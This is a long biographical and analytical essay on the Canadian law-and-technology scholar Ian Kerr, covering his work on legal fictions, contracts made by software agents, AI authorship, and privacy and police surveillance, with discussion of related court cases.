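# Ian Kerr: the life and work of a philosopher and lawyer of technology

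## Who was Ian Kerr, and how did he come to technology law?

Ian Kerr (1965–2019) was a Canadian philosopher and lawyer who taught at the University of Ottawa, where he held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology. He wrote about what happens to legal and moral rules when machines do things people used to do, such as making contracts, watching people, diagnosing illness or choosing targets in war. He began this work in the late 1990s, when by his own account he knew of only one other Canadian common-law scholar in the field. People still read him because he was early to ask whether existing legal categories could cover such machines, and whether some tasks should be given to machines at all.

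Kerr grew up in Calgary and took a biology degree at the University of Alberta, planning to become a dentist. *Ian Kerr 1965-2019* (2019), a tribute by Michael Froomkin, a fellow law professor and co-author, reprinted a short autobiography in which Kerr said he changed course after noticing, late in the degree, that all his electives had been in philosophy. He stayed on for an honours degree in philosophy, then moved to the University of Western Ontario for a master's and a doctorate. There he became interested in law and entered law school before finishing the doctorate, while also teaching 800 students. He completed his thesis, *Legal Fictions*, in 1995. Some biographical summaries call it a doctorate in law, while Kerr called it a doctorate in philosophy, a small disagreement since the thesis was in the philosophy of law.

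Kerr came to technology more or less by accident. He had planned to spend his articling year (the apprenticeship that Canadian lawyers serve) writing appeal briefs for the Crown in Toronto, but a mentor talked him into joining a private firm instead. Then the dean of law at Western persuaded him to try a new post split between law, philosophy and information technology. Kerr joked that the dean had tricked him into it, and said the "prank" changed the course of his intellectual life.

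His move to Ottawa was more deliberate, at least on the university's side. Michael Geist, in *In Memoriam* (2019), recalled spending a day in the autumn of 1999 trying to recruit him. Geist had joined the law faculty about a year earlier and wanted to build a programme in law and technology, and Kerr had already published on computers as "intelligent agents" in electronic commerce. Kerr joined the faculty in 2000. The University of Ottawa's notice of his death (2019) dates his Canada Research Chair to 2001, though some other accounts give 2002. The federal government funds these research professorships, and the holder's university proposes the subject. Kerr asked for "ethics" in the title, which Geist thought prescient because the ethics of technology was not yet a common public concern. His appointment later grew to cover law, medicine, philosophy and information studies.

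### Legal fictions and the Dobson case

Before this, Kerr had worked on legal fictions. A legal fiction is a false assumption of fact that a court makes to reach a result under an existing rule. In a standard example from Roman law, the civil code applied only to citizens, so when trade brought foreigners into lawsuits, the courts pretended that certain foreigners were citizens instead of changing the code. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, on whom Kerr drew heavily, treated legal fictions as symptoms of illness, because courts use them when their rules no longer fit the life they are supposed to regulate. Kerr (1997), in *Pre-Natal Fictions and Post-Partum Actions*, applied Fuller's view to a case then before the New Brunswick courts.

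The Supreme Court of Canada set out the facts in *Dobson (Litigation Guardian of) v. Dobson* (1999). On 14 March 1993 Cynthia Dobson, 27 weeks pregnant, was driving towards Moncton in a snowstorm when she lost control on a patch of slush and hit an oncoming vehicle. Doctors delivered her son Ryan by Caesarean section the same day, and he has permanent impairments, including cerebral palsy. His grandfather sued Cynthia Dobson on Ryan's behalf, alleging careless driving. Ryan's father owned the car and carried compulsory insurance, so the suit was a way to seek money for the boy's care rather than a real family dispute.

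Under an old common law rule, a human being becomes a legal person at birth, and until then the foetus is part of its mother. A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a human being or a corporation. The rule was an obstacle for Ryan because the crash happened before he was born. The trial judge, Justice Miller, thought Ryan could sue anyway. He reasoned that a child can sue a parent, and can sue a stranger for injuries suffered before birth, so it was a "reasonable progression" to let a child sue his mother for such injuries. The New Brunswick Court of Appeal agreed within twelve days of hearing the appeal.

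Kerr began his objection with the history because he thought the judges had adopted an old legal fiction without noticing. The fiction came from inheritance law. In *Thellusson v. Woodford* (1798), a man had left property to his grandchildren, including any born "in due time afterwards", and his son's wife was pregnant with twins when he died. Only living persons could inherit, so the court treated the twins as already born. It did this to carry out the dead man's wishes, not to protect the rights of the unborn.

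In 1933 the Supreme Court of Canada extended the fiction to the law of injuries. A woman had fallen while getting off a Montreal tram, and her child was born two months later with club feet. The majority let the child sue the tramway company, appealing to "natural justice" and to the fact that property law already treated the unborn as persons. One judge dissented on the ground that the fiction belonged only to property law. Kerr complained that the majority never explained why a device for interpreting wills should determine who can claim for an injury.

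Later judges tried to avoid relying on the fiction. In *Duval v. Seguin* (1972), an Ontario case about a child born with brain damage after a collision, Justice Fraser held that he did not need to decide whether the foetus was a person. He reasoned that a careless driver can foresee that some people on the road will be pregnant, so the unborn child is a "foreseeable plaintiff", and the claim is complete once the child is born with injuries. Most commentators thought this made the fiction unnecessary.

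Kerr thought it was still there, only hidden. Negligence law requires people to take care towards other *persons* whom their acts may foreseeably harm, and a plaintiff is by definition a person. At the moment of the crash there was no such person as Ann Duval. Her birth was foreseeable, but that made her only a potential plaintiff, who is no more a plaintiff than a potential newborn is a newborn. An Australian court had tried to avoid the difficulty by saying that a potential relationship between driver and foetus "crystallized" at birth. Kerr answered that the driver would still have a perfect defence, since he owed the child no duty when he drove carelessly, and was no longer driving carelessly by the time he owed one. To find him liable, a judge must pretend either that the foetus was already a person or that the driver breached a duty that did not yet exist.

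Kerr addressed an obvious counterexample. Suppose a manufacturer makes a defective baby toy in 1997, a father buys it in 1999, and it injures a child who was not even conceived when it left the factory. The child can surely sue. Kerr agreed, but said the cases differ in when the injury occurs, because the toy hurts a living child, while the collision hurt a foetus. But Justice Fraser had said that Ann was suing for what she had suffered *since* birth. If the harm is living with brain damage, a living person suffers it too, and the two cases look much more alike. Kerr mostly asserted that the injury occurred at the moment of the crash, and much of his argument depends on this.

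His account of how fictions damage the rules around them does not depend on the point. He set the cases out as syllogisms. In the inheritance case the rule was that only persons alive at the time can inherit, and the court changed the *fact* by pretending that the twins were alive. In *Duval* the fact stayed true, since nobody claimed that Ann was already a person, but the *rule* changed to protect "persons and potential persons". Judges had adopted the fiction to keep a rule intact, but after enough repetition the rule had changed, without any legislature voting for the new one or any judge arguing for it. By 1981 an Ontario family court was prepared to call a foetus "a child in need of protection" from its mother's drinking.

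Kerr argued that Justice Miller's "reasonable progression" in the Dobsons' case relied on two meanings of the word "child". The child who can sue a parent has already been born, whereas the law regards a child injured in the womb by a stranger as part of its mother. A stranger's car threatens mother and foetus in similar ways, so it may make sense to treat them alike in a claim against him. This does not work when the mother is the driver, because if the foetus is part of her and nobody can sue herself, the fiction has nothing to apply to.

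The Court of Appeal had tried to keep its ruling narrow. It said that a pregnant woman owes the public a duty to drive carefully, and so owes it to her unborn child, but that smoking and drinking are lifestyle choices "peculiar to parenthood" for which her child could not sue. Kerr replied that the foetus belongs to "the public" only if one has already pretended that it is a person. He also thought this distinction would widen liability. Rollerblading, sailing, spraying weedkiller on crops and shopping in a crowded mall all carry some risk to other people, so under the court's test a child could sue over any of them.

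He did not oppose all protection for the unborn, and he said he had no objection in principle to a limited right to sue. This is slightly awkward for his argument, because the point about potential plaintiffs, if it is sound, defeats claims against careless strangers as much as claims against mothers. Claims against mothers differ because they involve a woman's control over her own body and life, and Kerr complained that the New Brunswick courts had avoided discussing this by reasoning through a fiction.

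The Supreme Court of Canada did discuss it, and on 9 July 1999 ruled for Cynthia Dobson by seven votes to two. Justice Cory, for the majority, asked whether mother and foetus were close enough for a duty of care to arise, and then whether public policy ruled one out. On the first question he assumed, "without deciding", that they could count as separate legal entities. On the second, he held that policy did rule out a duty. Everything a pregnant woman does may affect the foetus, he reasoned, so a duty of care would let courts inspect her diet, her work and her housekeeping, and no judge could write a workable standard of conduct for her. If Canadians wanted insurance money to reach children like Ryan, legislatures could arrange it, as the British Parliament had done in 1976.

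So Kerr got the result he had argued for, though not on his main ground. Justice Cory remarked that the 1933 tramway decision rested partly on a borrowed fiction, and saw no need to settle how it fitted with *Duval*. He quoted Kerr's passage on rollerblading and weedkiller at some length to support the view that the Court of Appeal's test would spread liability widely. In answer to that passage, the two dissenting judges said that a woman who must already take care around other road users loses no freedom if she owes the same care to the child she will bear. Justice McLachlin, who was with the majority, objected that this would make a child's claim depend on whether somebody else happened to be at risk. Alberta courts later relied on the ruling to stop a similar suit for a girl whose mother had crashed on New Year's Eve of 2000.

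None of this concerns computers, but it clearly influenced Kerr's later work on them. He noted in the article that the law calls kings and corporations persons precisely so that they can sue, and that nobody owes a duty of care to a dog, adding in a footnote, "At least, not yet." In his paper on electronic agents, which covers software that makes contracts, he again found lawyers tempted to rely on legal fictions.

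### Students, co-authors and We Robot

At Ottawa, Kerr taught first-year contracts and two courses he designed, Building Better Humans? and The Laws of Robotics. Their titles match the two halves of his research described in his official biography: putting machine parts into people, and handing human tasks and decisions to machines. He helped set up a master's degree in law and technology, which had hundreds of graduates by 2019, and an exchange course, known to everyone as Techno-Rico, with the University of Puerto Rico. Geist remembered lectures that opened with music and used elaborate slides. Kerr won eight teaching awards and citations at Western and Ottawa.

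He also brought students into his research earlier than law schools usually do. Each year he hired six to eight undergraduate law students as assistants, some in their first year. Cherolyn Knapp, who was in the first contracts class he taught at Ottawa, wrote in a comment on Geist's tribute that he took her on the following summer. According to the biography that Froomkin reprinted, students went with him to government hearings and court appearances and co-wrote publications with him, and his best graduate students taught university courses alongside him.

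Friends wrote the tributes within days of his death, so their praise may be generous. The list of people he wrote with is stronger evidence. Geist counted sixteen co-authors in Kerr's last decade alone. Jason Millar and Katie Szilagyi wrote with him on robots, and Carys Craig wrote a late article with him about whether an AI can be an author. The computer scientist Joelle Pineau was another co-author. Kerr, Valerie Steeves and Carole Lucock edited the main book from the Identity Trail, a large project on anonymity and privacy that Kerr led. He also co-wrote *Managing the Law*, a textbook for business students.

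In 2012 Kerr launched his best-known joint venture, the We Robot conference on the law and policy of robotics, with Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Markus Wagner. (Geist names all four as founders, and HP McGarry's *Obituary for Ian Randall Kerr* (2019) also mentions three colleagues, but Froomkin's tribute lists only Calo, Kerr and himself.) Robotics law hardly existed as a subject then, and young scholars had few places to present work on it. Geist considered We Robot the leading conference of its kind by 2019, and it was due to come to Ottawa for the first time in 2020.

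*Robot Law* (2016), edited by Calo, Froomkin and Kerr, grew out of those meetings, and the editors launched it at one of them. It collected papers on how the law should classify robots, who is responsible for what they do, and whether armies should use them. Outside the university, Kerr also campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and addressed member states at the United Nations about it.

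Kerr died in Ottawa in August 2019, aged 54, of complications from cancer. The university and the family's obituary give the date as 27 August. Geist wrote in a tribute that day that Kerr had died the night before, which is probably why some reference works give 26 August. In December 2019, alumni of Western's law school set up an award in his name for its students. The University of Ottawa created the Ian R. Kerr Memorial Fund and a set of fellowships. Its Centre for Law, Technology and Society, of which he was a founding member, still had a page for the fund in December 2025.

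## Who is bound when software makes a contract, and can software be an author?

In the late 1990s the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes for the provinces, commissioned Kerr to study whether computers can enter into contracts, a question that seemed strange at the time. He wrote a study paper and joined the working group on electronic commerce. In a later essay on AI and the death of contract, Kerr recalled that the group first argued over what to call software that makes deals without a human reviewing each one, and settled on "electronic agent", the term he supported. The group then debated whether the law should treat such software as a mere instrument or as something more, and Kerr lost that argument. *Spirits in the Material World* (Kerr 1999) sets out his position at length.

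The electronic agents of the time were fairly simple. Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at the MIT Media Lab, let people create a program to buy or sell something for them, with a target price, a limit and a deadline. Buyers could choose an "anxious", "cool-headed" or "frugal" program, which differed in how their bids rose over time. All Kasbah users had accepted the same rules beforehand, which left little to dispute. Kerr expected later programs to move around an open network, learn from experience and bargain with strangers' programs, so that some of their deals would surprise the people using them even when nothing had malfunctioned.

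### Why contract law struggles with software

A vending machine poses no problem for contract law, even though its owner doesn't know about each sale. The owner has made a standing offer at a fixed price, and the buyer accepts it by inserting a coin. The problem Kerr raises comes when software works out the terms, because the software then generates the offer instead of only conveying it.

Kerr argued that the software cannot itself be a party to the contract. A party must be a legal person, and software is not one. A party must also have the mental capacity to contract, which is why the law lets minors out of many agreements. (This rule partly protects weak bargainers, and Kerr wondered in a footnote whether contract law might one day have to protect people with obsolete software from people with better software.) Finally, a contract requires a "meeting of the minds", in which each side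 freely makes a commitment to the other, and software does not freely commit to anything.

Lawyers usually answer worries about minds by citing the objective theory of contract, under which common-law courts look at how people behave and not at what they privately intend. In *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), Justice Blackburn held that a man who acts so that a reasonable person would think he is agreeing is bound as if he had meant to agree. On this theory, an acceptance shown on a screen might be enough. Kerr accepted this argument where the software only passes on its user's decision. He thought it failed where the software produces an offer that the user neither knew of nor predicted, because the user has then done nothing to suggest agreement to those terms. A stranger might reasonably believe that the software itself was agreeing, but that would not create a contract with the software, because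 it cannot bind itself.

Kerr's argument about the limits of the objective theory is less convincing than it looks. When someone connects a purchasing program to the internet in a company's name, a reasonable supplier might take that as agreement to whatever the program orders. Kerr came close to this view later in the same article. To justify holding users liable, he compared them to a person who signs a contract without reading it and is bound because other people will rely on the signature. If the comparison works, the objective theory covers much of what he had said it could not.

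### A person or a tool?

One solution was to make the electronic agent a legal person, an idea others had discussed before Kerr. Lawrence Solum wrote about legal personhood for AI in 1992, and in 1996 Curtis Karnow examined liability for intelligent software, while Tom Allen and Robin Widdison asked whether computers can make contracts. Following Allen and Widdison, Kerr considered whether software might be granted personhood because it morally deserved it, because it behaved socially like a person, or because granting it was convenient. He quickly dismissed the moral case, since the programs of 1999 were no more moral agents than "our toasters and fridges". Behaving like a person showed only that the idea of software personhood was coherent, not that it was a good one.

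Convenience was a more serious argument for treating software as a legal person. Karnow had argued that people should not be liable for results that nobody could have foreseen. If the software is a person, a bizarre offer is its own act and does not bind the user. Kerr objected that a person with duties and no rights would be odd, and that it might be impossible to say what the person was, because a program can rewrite itself and run on several machines that different people maintain. Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry", which would certify programs and charge a higher premium for more intelligent ones. Kerr thought this an expensive way to do what a few amendments to contract law could do, especially as many deals cross borders. He accepted that software that injures people might someday need a registry.

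Legislators preferred to treat the software as a tool. The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributed whatever a computer system does to the person using it, and American drafters did much the same. The Canadian Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, which came out of Kerr's working group, differs slightly. Its section 21 allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a human being or another electronic agent, but leaves open whose intention counts. *Robot Law*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, says the rule hides this question without answering it. In their comments, the drafters wrote more bluntly that an electronic agent is "a tool, not an agent in law".

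Kerr saw some merit in attribution. Users can program and monitor their software, and will do so more carefully if its mistakes cost them money. But the rule gave software an unlimited power to bind its user. The new statutes protected a customer who typed 10,000,000 when she meant 10, but mostly did not protect a company whose software made a comparable error. A supplier could also accept an offer knowing that the company would never have wanted it. The law of mistake normally helps in such a case, but Kerr argued that attribution took this help away, because if the software's act is the company's act, nobody has made a mistake. One American draft had an exception for "electronic mistake", but its drafters did not define the term, either by oversight or by choice.

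### Borrowing from the law of agency

Kerr thought that lawyers had wrongly assumed software must be either a person or a tool, and he found a counterexample in Roman slavery. Slaves were not persons under Roman civil law, yet they carried on most of Rome's commerce, and some ran banks. A slave could make a contract that bound an outsider to the master. The master owed nothing unless he had authorised the deal beforehand, so he could send a slave out without instructions and enforce only the bargains he liked. Kerr cited this as a rule to avoid, but he concluded from the Roman example that the law can let an intermediary change other people's obligations without giving the intermediary any rights.

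He then turned to the modern law of agency, the rules on when one party (the agent) can bind another (the principal) in dealings with a third party. These rules apply only to persons, so a legislature would have to extend them to software. Kerr thought this was a small step. A child can make a contract as an agent that the child could not make alone, because the intention that matters is the principal's. According to a standard English textbook, the agent may not even need to know that it has authority. Kerr would keep only the rules between the user and third parties, and leave out the duties that agents and principals owe each other, since software can neither perform nor enforce duties.

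The most important of these concern authority. An electronic agent has *actual authority* if its user consented, expressly or by implication, to what it does. It has *apparent authority* if the user's words or conduct make it look as though the software acts for the user, and an outsider relies on this. The user cannot then deny that authority. If the software had no authority, the user may still adopt the deal afterwards, which is called *ratification*. An *undisclosed principal*, one whose existence the outsider did not know about, cannot ratify, because the outsider never intended to deal with that person. Kerr liked this last rule because it would give companies a reason to tell people that they were dealing with software acting for somebody else.

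His most detailed example was a factory "super-agent", a program that monitors stock levels, works out what the factory needs, and bids for supplies. It has to balance several priorities, such as bidding more urgently as stocks fall, not filling the warehouse, and favouring certain suppliers. Its users may be unable to predict how it will resolve conflicts between these priorities.

Kerr's super-agent had no budget, but it has one in this illustration. A furniture factory authorises it to spend $50,000 on timber. The priority on not running out happens to outweigh the others, and the program orders $400,000 worth in the factory's name. The supplier, which has sold to the factory for years, realises that the factory cannot want so much timber and accepts at once.

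If the software is a legal person, the contract is between the software and the supplier. The factory owes nothing, and the supplier has a claim against a program with no money, unless an insurer covers it. Under an attribution rule, the factory owes $400,000 and, if Kerr was right about the law of mistake, cannot escape the contract. Under the law of agency, the order does not bind the factory. It exceeded the program's actual authority, and the program had no apparent authority because the supplier knew better and did not rely on appearances. The factory could still ratify the order if, say, the price of timber jumped the next morning, which would put it uncomfortably close to the position of the cunning Roman master.

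### Does the proposal work?

Agency gives the fairest result in the illustration, but that supplier was trying to take advantage. Suppose instead that a new supplier, who knows nothing about the factory, fills the order in good faith. A business that sends out a purchasing program in its own name, and pays the bills month after month, gives outsiders who cannot see the budget good reason to think that the program may place orders. The program then probably has apparent authority, and the factory owes $400,000, as it would under attribution. The two rules give the same result for most honest outsiders.

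A user escapes liability only if the software exceeded her consent and nothing made it appear to be operating on her behalf. Kerr's wording makes it easy to miss that both conditions are required, because he wrote that the user is not liable in the first case and "likewise" not liable in the second.

Sometimes she will, and then an innocent supplier bears the loss. If the agent were human, the supplier could sue the agent instead, because, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, agents who act beyond their authority are liable for those acts, but software cannot pay damages. Kerr suggested that the developer might be liable in negligence when the software malfunctions, but he also insisted that a super-agent could make a terrible deal while working properly. The supplier would then pay for a program that somebody else chose and set up, which is hard to reconcile with Kerr's point that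 the user is best able to control the risk. There would also be plenty of litigation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability typically argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority, and every company with a purchasing program could try both arguments.

Actual authority has also turned out to be harder to determine than Kerr expected. He wrote that, because people program electronic agents, their instructions would not be ambiguous, at least "for the moment". He did foresee problems, and asked whether a program told to buy shares may open a line of credit to pay for them, and what happens if the lender is crooked. People now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which leaves a great deal out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), drawing on the American Restatement of agency law, explains that when the agent is human,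 the law fills such gaps with what the agent reasonably understood the principal to want. Kerr had removed the agent's side of the relationship, so a court would have no agent whose understanding it could examine. It would have to work out what the user would have agreed to, often from the user's own testimony after the deal had gone wrong.

The problem is harder when both sides use software. In the illustration, a person at the supplier spotted the mistake. If the supplier's own program had accepted the order, nobody there would have known about the mistake, and nobody would have relied on the order until the timber was loaded onto a truck. Kerr noticed that this complicates attribution, and mentioned in a footnote that software at the other end would complicate agency too, but he did not work the problem out.

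So the proposal mainly adds an exception for outsiders who know, or should know, that the user would not have agreed. The exception is worth having, but a legislature could add it to an attribution rule without mentioning agency.

### What the law does now

UNCITRAL did roughly this in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person using the system, but the other party cannot rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The timber factory would have a good chance of escaping the contract, as it would under Kerr's proposal.

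A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. All the common-law provinces, Yukon and Nunavut have enacted the older Canadian Act, according to Slaw's *Electronic Real Estate Transactions*. The view that prevailed over Kerr's in the working group therefore became the basis of the law in most of the country.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a statement rather than a contract. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to compensate the customer. This is another example of attribution, and the company had tried to use the idea of software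 as a person in the way Kerr would have feared.

The agency approach has done better among scholars. Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed it in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), and Kerr said generously that they had done so "with much greater precision and care". But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law. The critics it cites include Anthony Bellia, who thought the relationship between a bot and its user would be "unrecognizable" as agency, and Shawn Bayern, who thought agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected behaviour. The consensus does not refute Kerr, who agreed that a statute would have to extend agency law to software. Bayern's complaint is harder to answer, because a short exception to attribution can achieve much of what agency law would.

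### From promises to authorship

Kerr's later essay was about "smart contracts", computer code that carries out a bargain automatically, so that neither side has to keep a promise or trust the other to keep one. He was now less concerned with who pays, and worried that people who dealt with each other in this way might get worse at promising and trusting. As a first-year law student he had read Grant Gilmore's *The Death of Contract* (1974), and took from it that contract law is something people made, not a product of slow evolution. He doubted that contract would die, though, and admitted that his thinking had "only just begun".

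The idea that a legal institution exists for the sake of relations between people is much more prominent in Kerr's last paper, *The Death of the AI Author* (Craig and Kerr, 2021). He wrote it with Carys Craig, a copyright scholar at Osgoode Hall Law School, and they presented it at We Robot in April 2019. They were answering scholars who thought that, as programs became more sophisticated, copyright law could recognise them as authors without much adjustment. Craig and Kerr argued that AI authorship is a category mistake, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. Kerr (2019) added, in a summary on his website with the same title, that the mistake had nothing to do with machines' present or even potential abilities.

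Craig and Kerr started from an old criticism of copyright law. The law tends to picture a "romantic" author, a solitary genius who creates from nothing, whereas real authors borrow from one another and write for readers who respond. Craig and Kerr thought this criticism weakened the case for machine authorship. It might seem to strengthen that case, because if human authors only rework what they have read, a program can do that too. But they argued that a program looks like an author only to someone who still holds the romantic picture, in which an author is an independent source of new works. Without that picture, authorship is a way for people to communicate and, by communicating, to form themselves and their relationships. They therefore asked what an author must *be*, rather than what an author must *do*, as others had. On their account, a program's output can lack an author even if it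 looks exactly like a poem.

One practical consequence is that nobody would own such output. *Can machines be authors* (2019), a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, quoted Craig and Kerr to support leaving it in the public domain.

James Grimmelmann, who had earlier told copyright scholars to stop speculating about computer authorship, reviewed the paper for a memorial symposium that was also called *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*. He admired it and said it had shown him that the subject was worth pursuing. He read it as saying that taking part in relationships and exchanges of meaning, not biology, makes someone human in the relevant sense. He wrote that AIs, or at least "the kind of AIs we have today", do not take part. He compared treating one as an author to introducing a cardboard cutout to one's friends.

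His small qualification creates a problem for the paper's argument. If taking part is what counts, whether software can do it depends on what software is like, and the answer may change. In that case, Craig and Kerr would have made a correct observation about the AI of 2019 rather than found a category mistake. Chatbots now carry on long exchanges with their readers and revise a text in response to objections. Craig and Kerr could reply that real communication requires both parties to have selves. They may be right, but that reply depends on whether machines can have selves, and they had said that the abilities of machines were irrelevant.

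Courts have reached the same result on narrower grounds. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image in the United States, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. Moruzzi's *Big Tech is wrong* recounts that a federal appeals court ruled on 18 March 2025 that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act of 1976. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). The appeals court was interpreting a statute, so it did not need a theory of authorship. Because Thaler had claimed no authorship for himself, the case did not settle how much a human must contribute. The US Copyright Office has partly answered that question. Mills reports that, for the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected the text and the arrangement, which a person had chosen, but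 not the AI-generated images, and that it does not consider prompts alone a sufficient human contribution.

Canada's first case on the question began in 2024, when CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked the Federal Court to declare that only humans can be authors (Dawson College, *Can AI be an author?*, 2024). The dispute is over SURYAST, an image that a man registered, listing an AI system as co-author. The registration proves little, because Canada's copyright office registers works automatically, without looking at them. CIPPIC pointed out that the man had called his registrations "legal test cases" (Excess Copyright, February 2026).

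## How did he think automated systems threaten privacy and free choice?

Much of Kerr's thinking about privacy came out of On the Identity Trail, the project he led on anonymity and on how people prove who they are online. It ran for four years. SSHRC, the federal council for social science and humanities research, funded it, according to CIPPIC's *On the Identity Trail Project*. Kerr put the grant at four million dollars in *Books*, a page of his website, and Geist (2009), in *Lessons From the Identity Trail*, called it one of the largest the council had ever made. The team included philosophers, psychologists, lawyers, cryptographers and engineers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2009) was a partner and helped with public events and student training.

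The project's main book, *Lessons from the Identity Trail* (2009), has 28 chapters, which its 35 authors worked on together over two years at workshops in Paris, Bologna and Ottawa. One chapter compared five countries and found that their laws did little to protect anonymity. Kerr's introduction retold Plato's story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill a king. Plato wanted to know why anyone who could act unseen would behave well, and Kerr thought the internet had made this a practical question. He also thought people were losing the ability to act unseen. In a later chapter, which Kerr summarised in *Book Chapters*, he and Jennifer Barrigar argued that the early network left people anonymous by default, while the newer one made it possible to monitor nearly every transaction.

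### Engineered consent

The book's opening chapter, "Soft Surveillance, Hard Consent", which Kerr wrote with Barrigar, Jacquelyn Burkell and Katie Black, is about how organisations get people to hand over information. The sociologist Gary Marx had used the word "soft" for surveillance that relies on polite requests. Kerr and his co-authors argued that governments and companies had learned from psychology that a polite request, if carefully designed, works as well as force or deceit. One of their examples was a notice in a Canadian airport that let passengers choose between "volunteering" for a search and missing their flight, a choice they doubted was voluntary.

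Privacy laws often let people withdraw consent later, but the chapter drew on decision research to explain why few people would do so. Morgan, Farber and Sinor (2009) noted in *On the identity trail*, their review of the book, that timing is part of the reason, because it affects how large the benefits and losses seem. Someone may get a discount today, while the loss of privacy may come years later or never be noticed. Kerr and his co-authors concluded that the law should require clearer agreement at the start from someone giving up personal information than from someone making an ordinary contract, and that the agreement should be a continuing one.

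Kerr's second remedy was to change the default settings. In 2009 Facebook gave users a panel for choosing who could see each thing they posted, but set names, profile pictures and other details to "everyone". In a newspaper article the next year, Kerr wrote that a company committed to privacy would start by assuming that people want others to have less access to their information. He returned to this in a 2017 essay, "The Devil Is in the Defaults". Courts also use defaults when they fill gaps in a contract with standard terms, but courts and legislatures choose those terms with the public good in mind, while a company chooses its software's settings for its own reasons. Kerr wanted a law requiring every new product to start on its strictest privacy settings.

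Neither remedy would achieve much alone. If every app started on its strictest setting, companies would ask people to loosen it, using the methods the 2009 chapter had described. A rule about defaults therefore needs the stricter rule about consent, but consent has lost many of its defenders. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that relying on consent moves work from companies to individuals, who must gather the information, make the decision and take the blame if things go wrong. A stricter consent rule could easily add to this work.

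In *Consent as Friction*, Guggenberger (2024) defends strict consent rules better than Kerr did. If the law makes consent hard enough to obtain, personalised advertising stops being profitable, and companies go back to matching advertisements to the page instead of the reader. This might well work, but it would do so by making companies give up asking for consent, without making people's choices any freer.

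*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) argues for relying less on consent and more on duties of trust. Kerr had suggested something similar in 2002, when he argued that internet service providers could owe their users duties of care and loyalty, because users depend on them and cannot check what they do with private messages. The law already imposes such duties in some relationships of dependence, which it calls fiduciary. Kerr's earlier idea now looks stronger than his later one, because a duty of loyalty still protects people who click "agree" without reading.

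Kerr also gave evidence to the House of Commons committee on privacy on 12 June 2012 and 4 April 2017. *A Tribute to Ian Kerr* (2021), an episode of Geist's podcast Law Bytes, includes clips from both appearances.

### Heat, smells and sniffer dogs

The police usually do not ask for consent. In Canada, section 8 of the Charter of Rights protects people from unreasonable searches, but only where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a man had no such expectation in the heat leaving his house, so police could scan the building with a heat camera without a warrant. Some lower courts then reasoned that smells also leave their container and enter public air. On that reasoning, a dog sniffing a suitcase is not searching it, so the police need no grounds for using the dog.

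Kerr and Jena McGill, then his student, attacked this reasoning in "Emanations, Snoop Dogs and Reasonable Expectations of Privacy" (2007), which grew out of workshops Kerr had given to 450 judges. They thought the courts had turned a question about how the police should treat people into one about physics. Heat and smell both drift outwards, but an informant had already told the police about Tessling's house, which made that case very different from taking a dog through a school to sniff the bags of children whom nobody suspects. Kerr used the term "information reductionism" for the courts' mistake of breaking information into pieces so small that none seems private. He worried more about later machines than about dogs, because bodies, phones and computers all give off information.

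The Supreme Court of Canada took up the question a year later in the case of a teenager known as A.M. On 7 November 2002, police brought a dog named Chief to a high school in Sarnia, Ontario, on the principal's standing invitation but with no particular suspicion. The school kept its students in their classrooms for up to two hours while Chief sniffed the backpacks in the gym. He reacted to A.M.'s, which held marijuana and psilocybin. The trial judge excluded the drugs as evidence and acquitted A.M. In *R. v. A.M.* (2008), six of the nine Supreme Court judges upheld the acquittal, and seven agreed that the sniff was a search.

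Kerr's website later said that the court had adopted "Dr. Kerr's central thesis" and had specifically referred to the article. The judgment supports only part of this claim. Justice Binnie, writing for himself and the Chief Justice, said that Kerr and McGill "rightly warn" about surveillance technologies under development, such as bees that detect bombs and sensors that scan crowds for criminal intentions. The warning comes from a footnote in their article, and Binnie did not act on it. He remarked that 1984 had passed without all of Orwell's fears coming true, and that courts should deal with such concerns as they arise.

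Elsewhere, Justice Binnie reasoned much as Kerr and McGill had. He thought generalising about "emanations" was little help, and refused to separate the sniff from the rest of what the police did. *Improving Privacy Protection, But by How Much?*, a comment on the case, says that after his reasons the "emanations" argument was no longer decisive. But the Ontario Court of Appeal had found a "significant difference" between dogs and heat cameras in 2006, before Kerr and McGill's article appeared.

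Justice Binnie also relied heavily on the narrower point that the heat camera had shown only that something in the house was warm, whereas the dog's sniff revealed what was in the bag. In *Searching For The Right Balance*, published in the *Ottawa Citizen* a few days later, Kerr (2008) quoted Justice Binnie's remark that police assemble scraps of information into a significant picture, and took it as a rejection of reductionism. He left out the next sentence, in which Justice Binnie said that this does not necessarily give the scraps constitutional protection. A court could follow that reasoning and still leave small pieces of data unprotected, the outcome Kerr feared.

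Kerr openly objected to the rest of the ruling. Police normally need reasonable grounds to *believe* that someone has committed an offence before they search. In *A.M.* and a companion case about a Calgary bus station, a narrow majority let them use dogs on a reasonable *suspicion*. Justice Binnie explained that under the higher standard, police could use dogs only when they no longer needed them. Kerr called this "the tail wagging the dog", because the court was lowering a constitutional standard to suit a tool. He also thought that suspicion was easy to invent and would fall unevenly on different groups.

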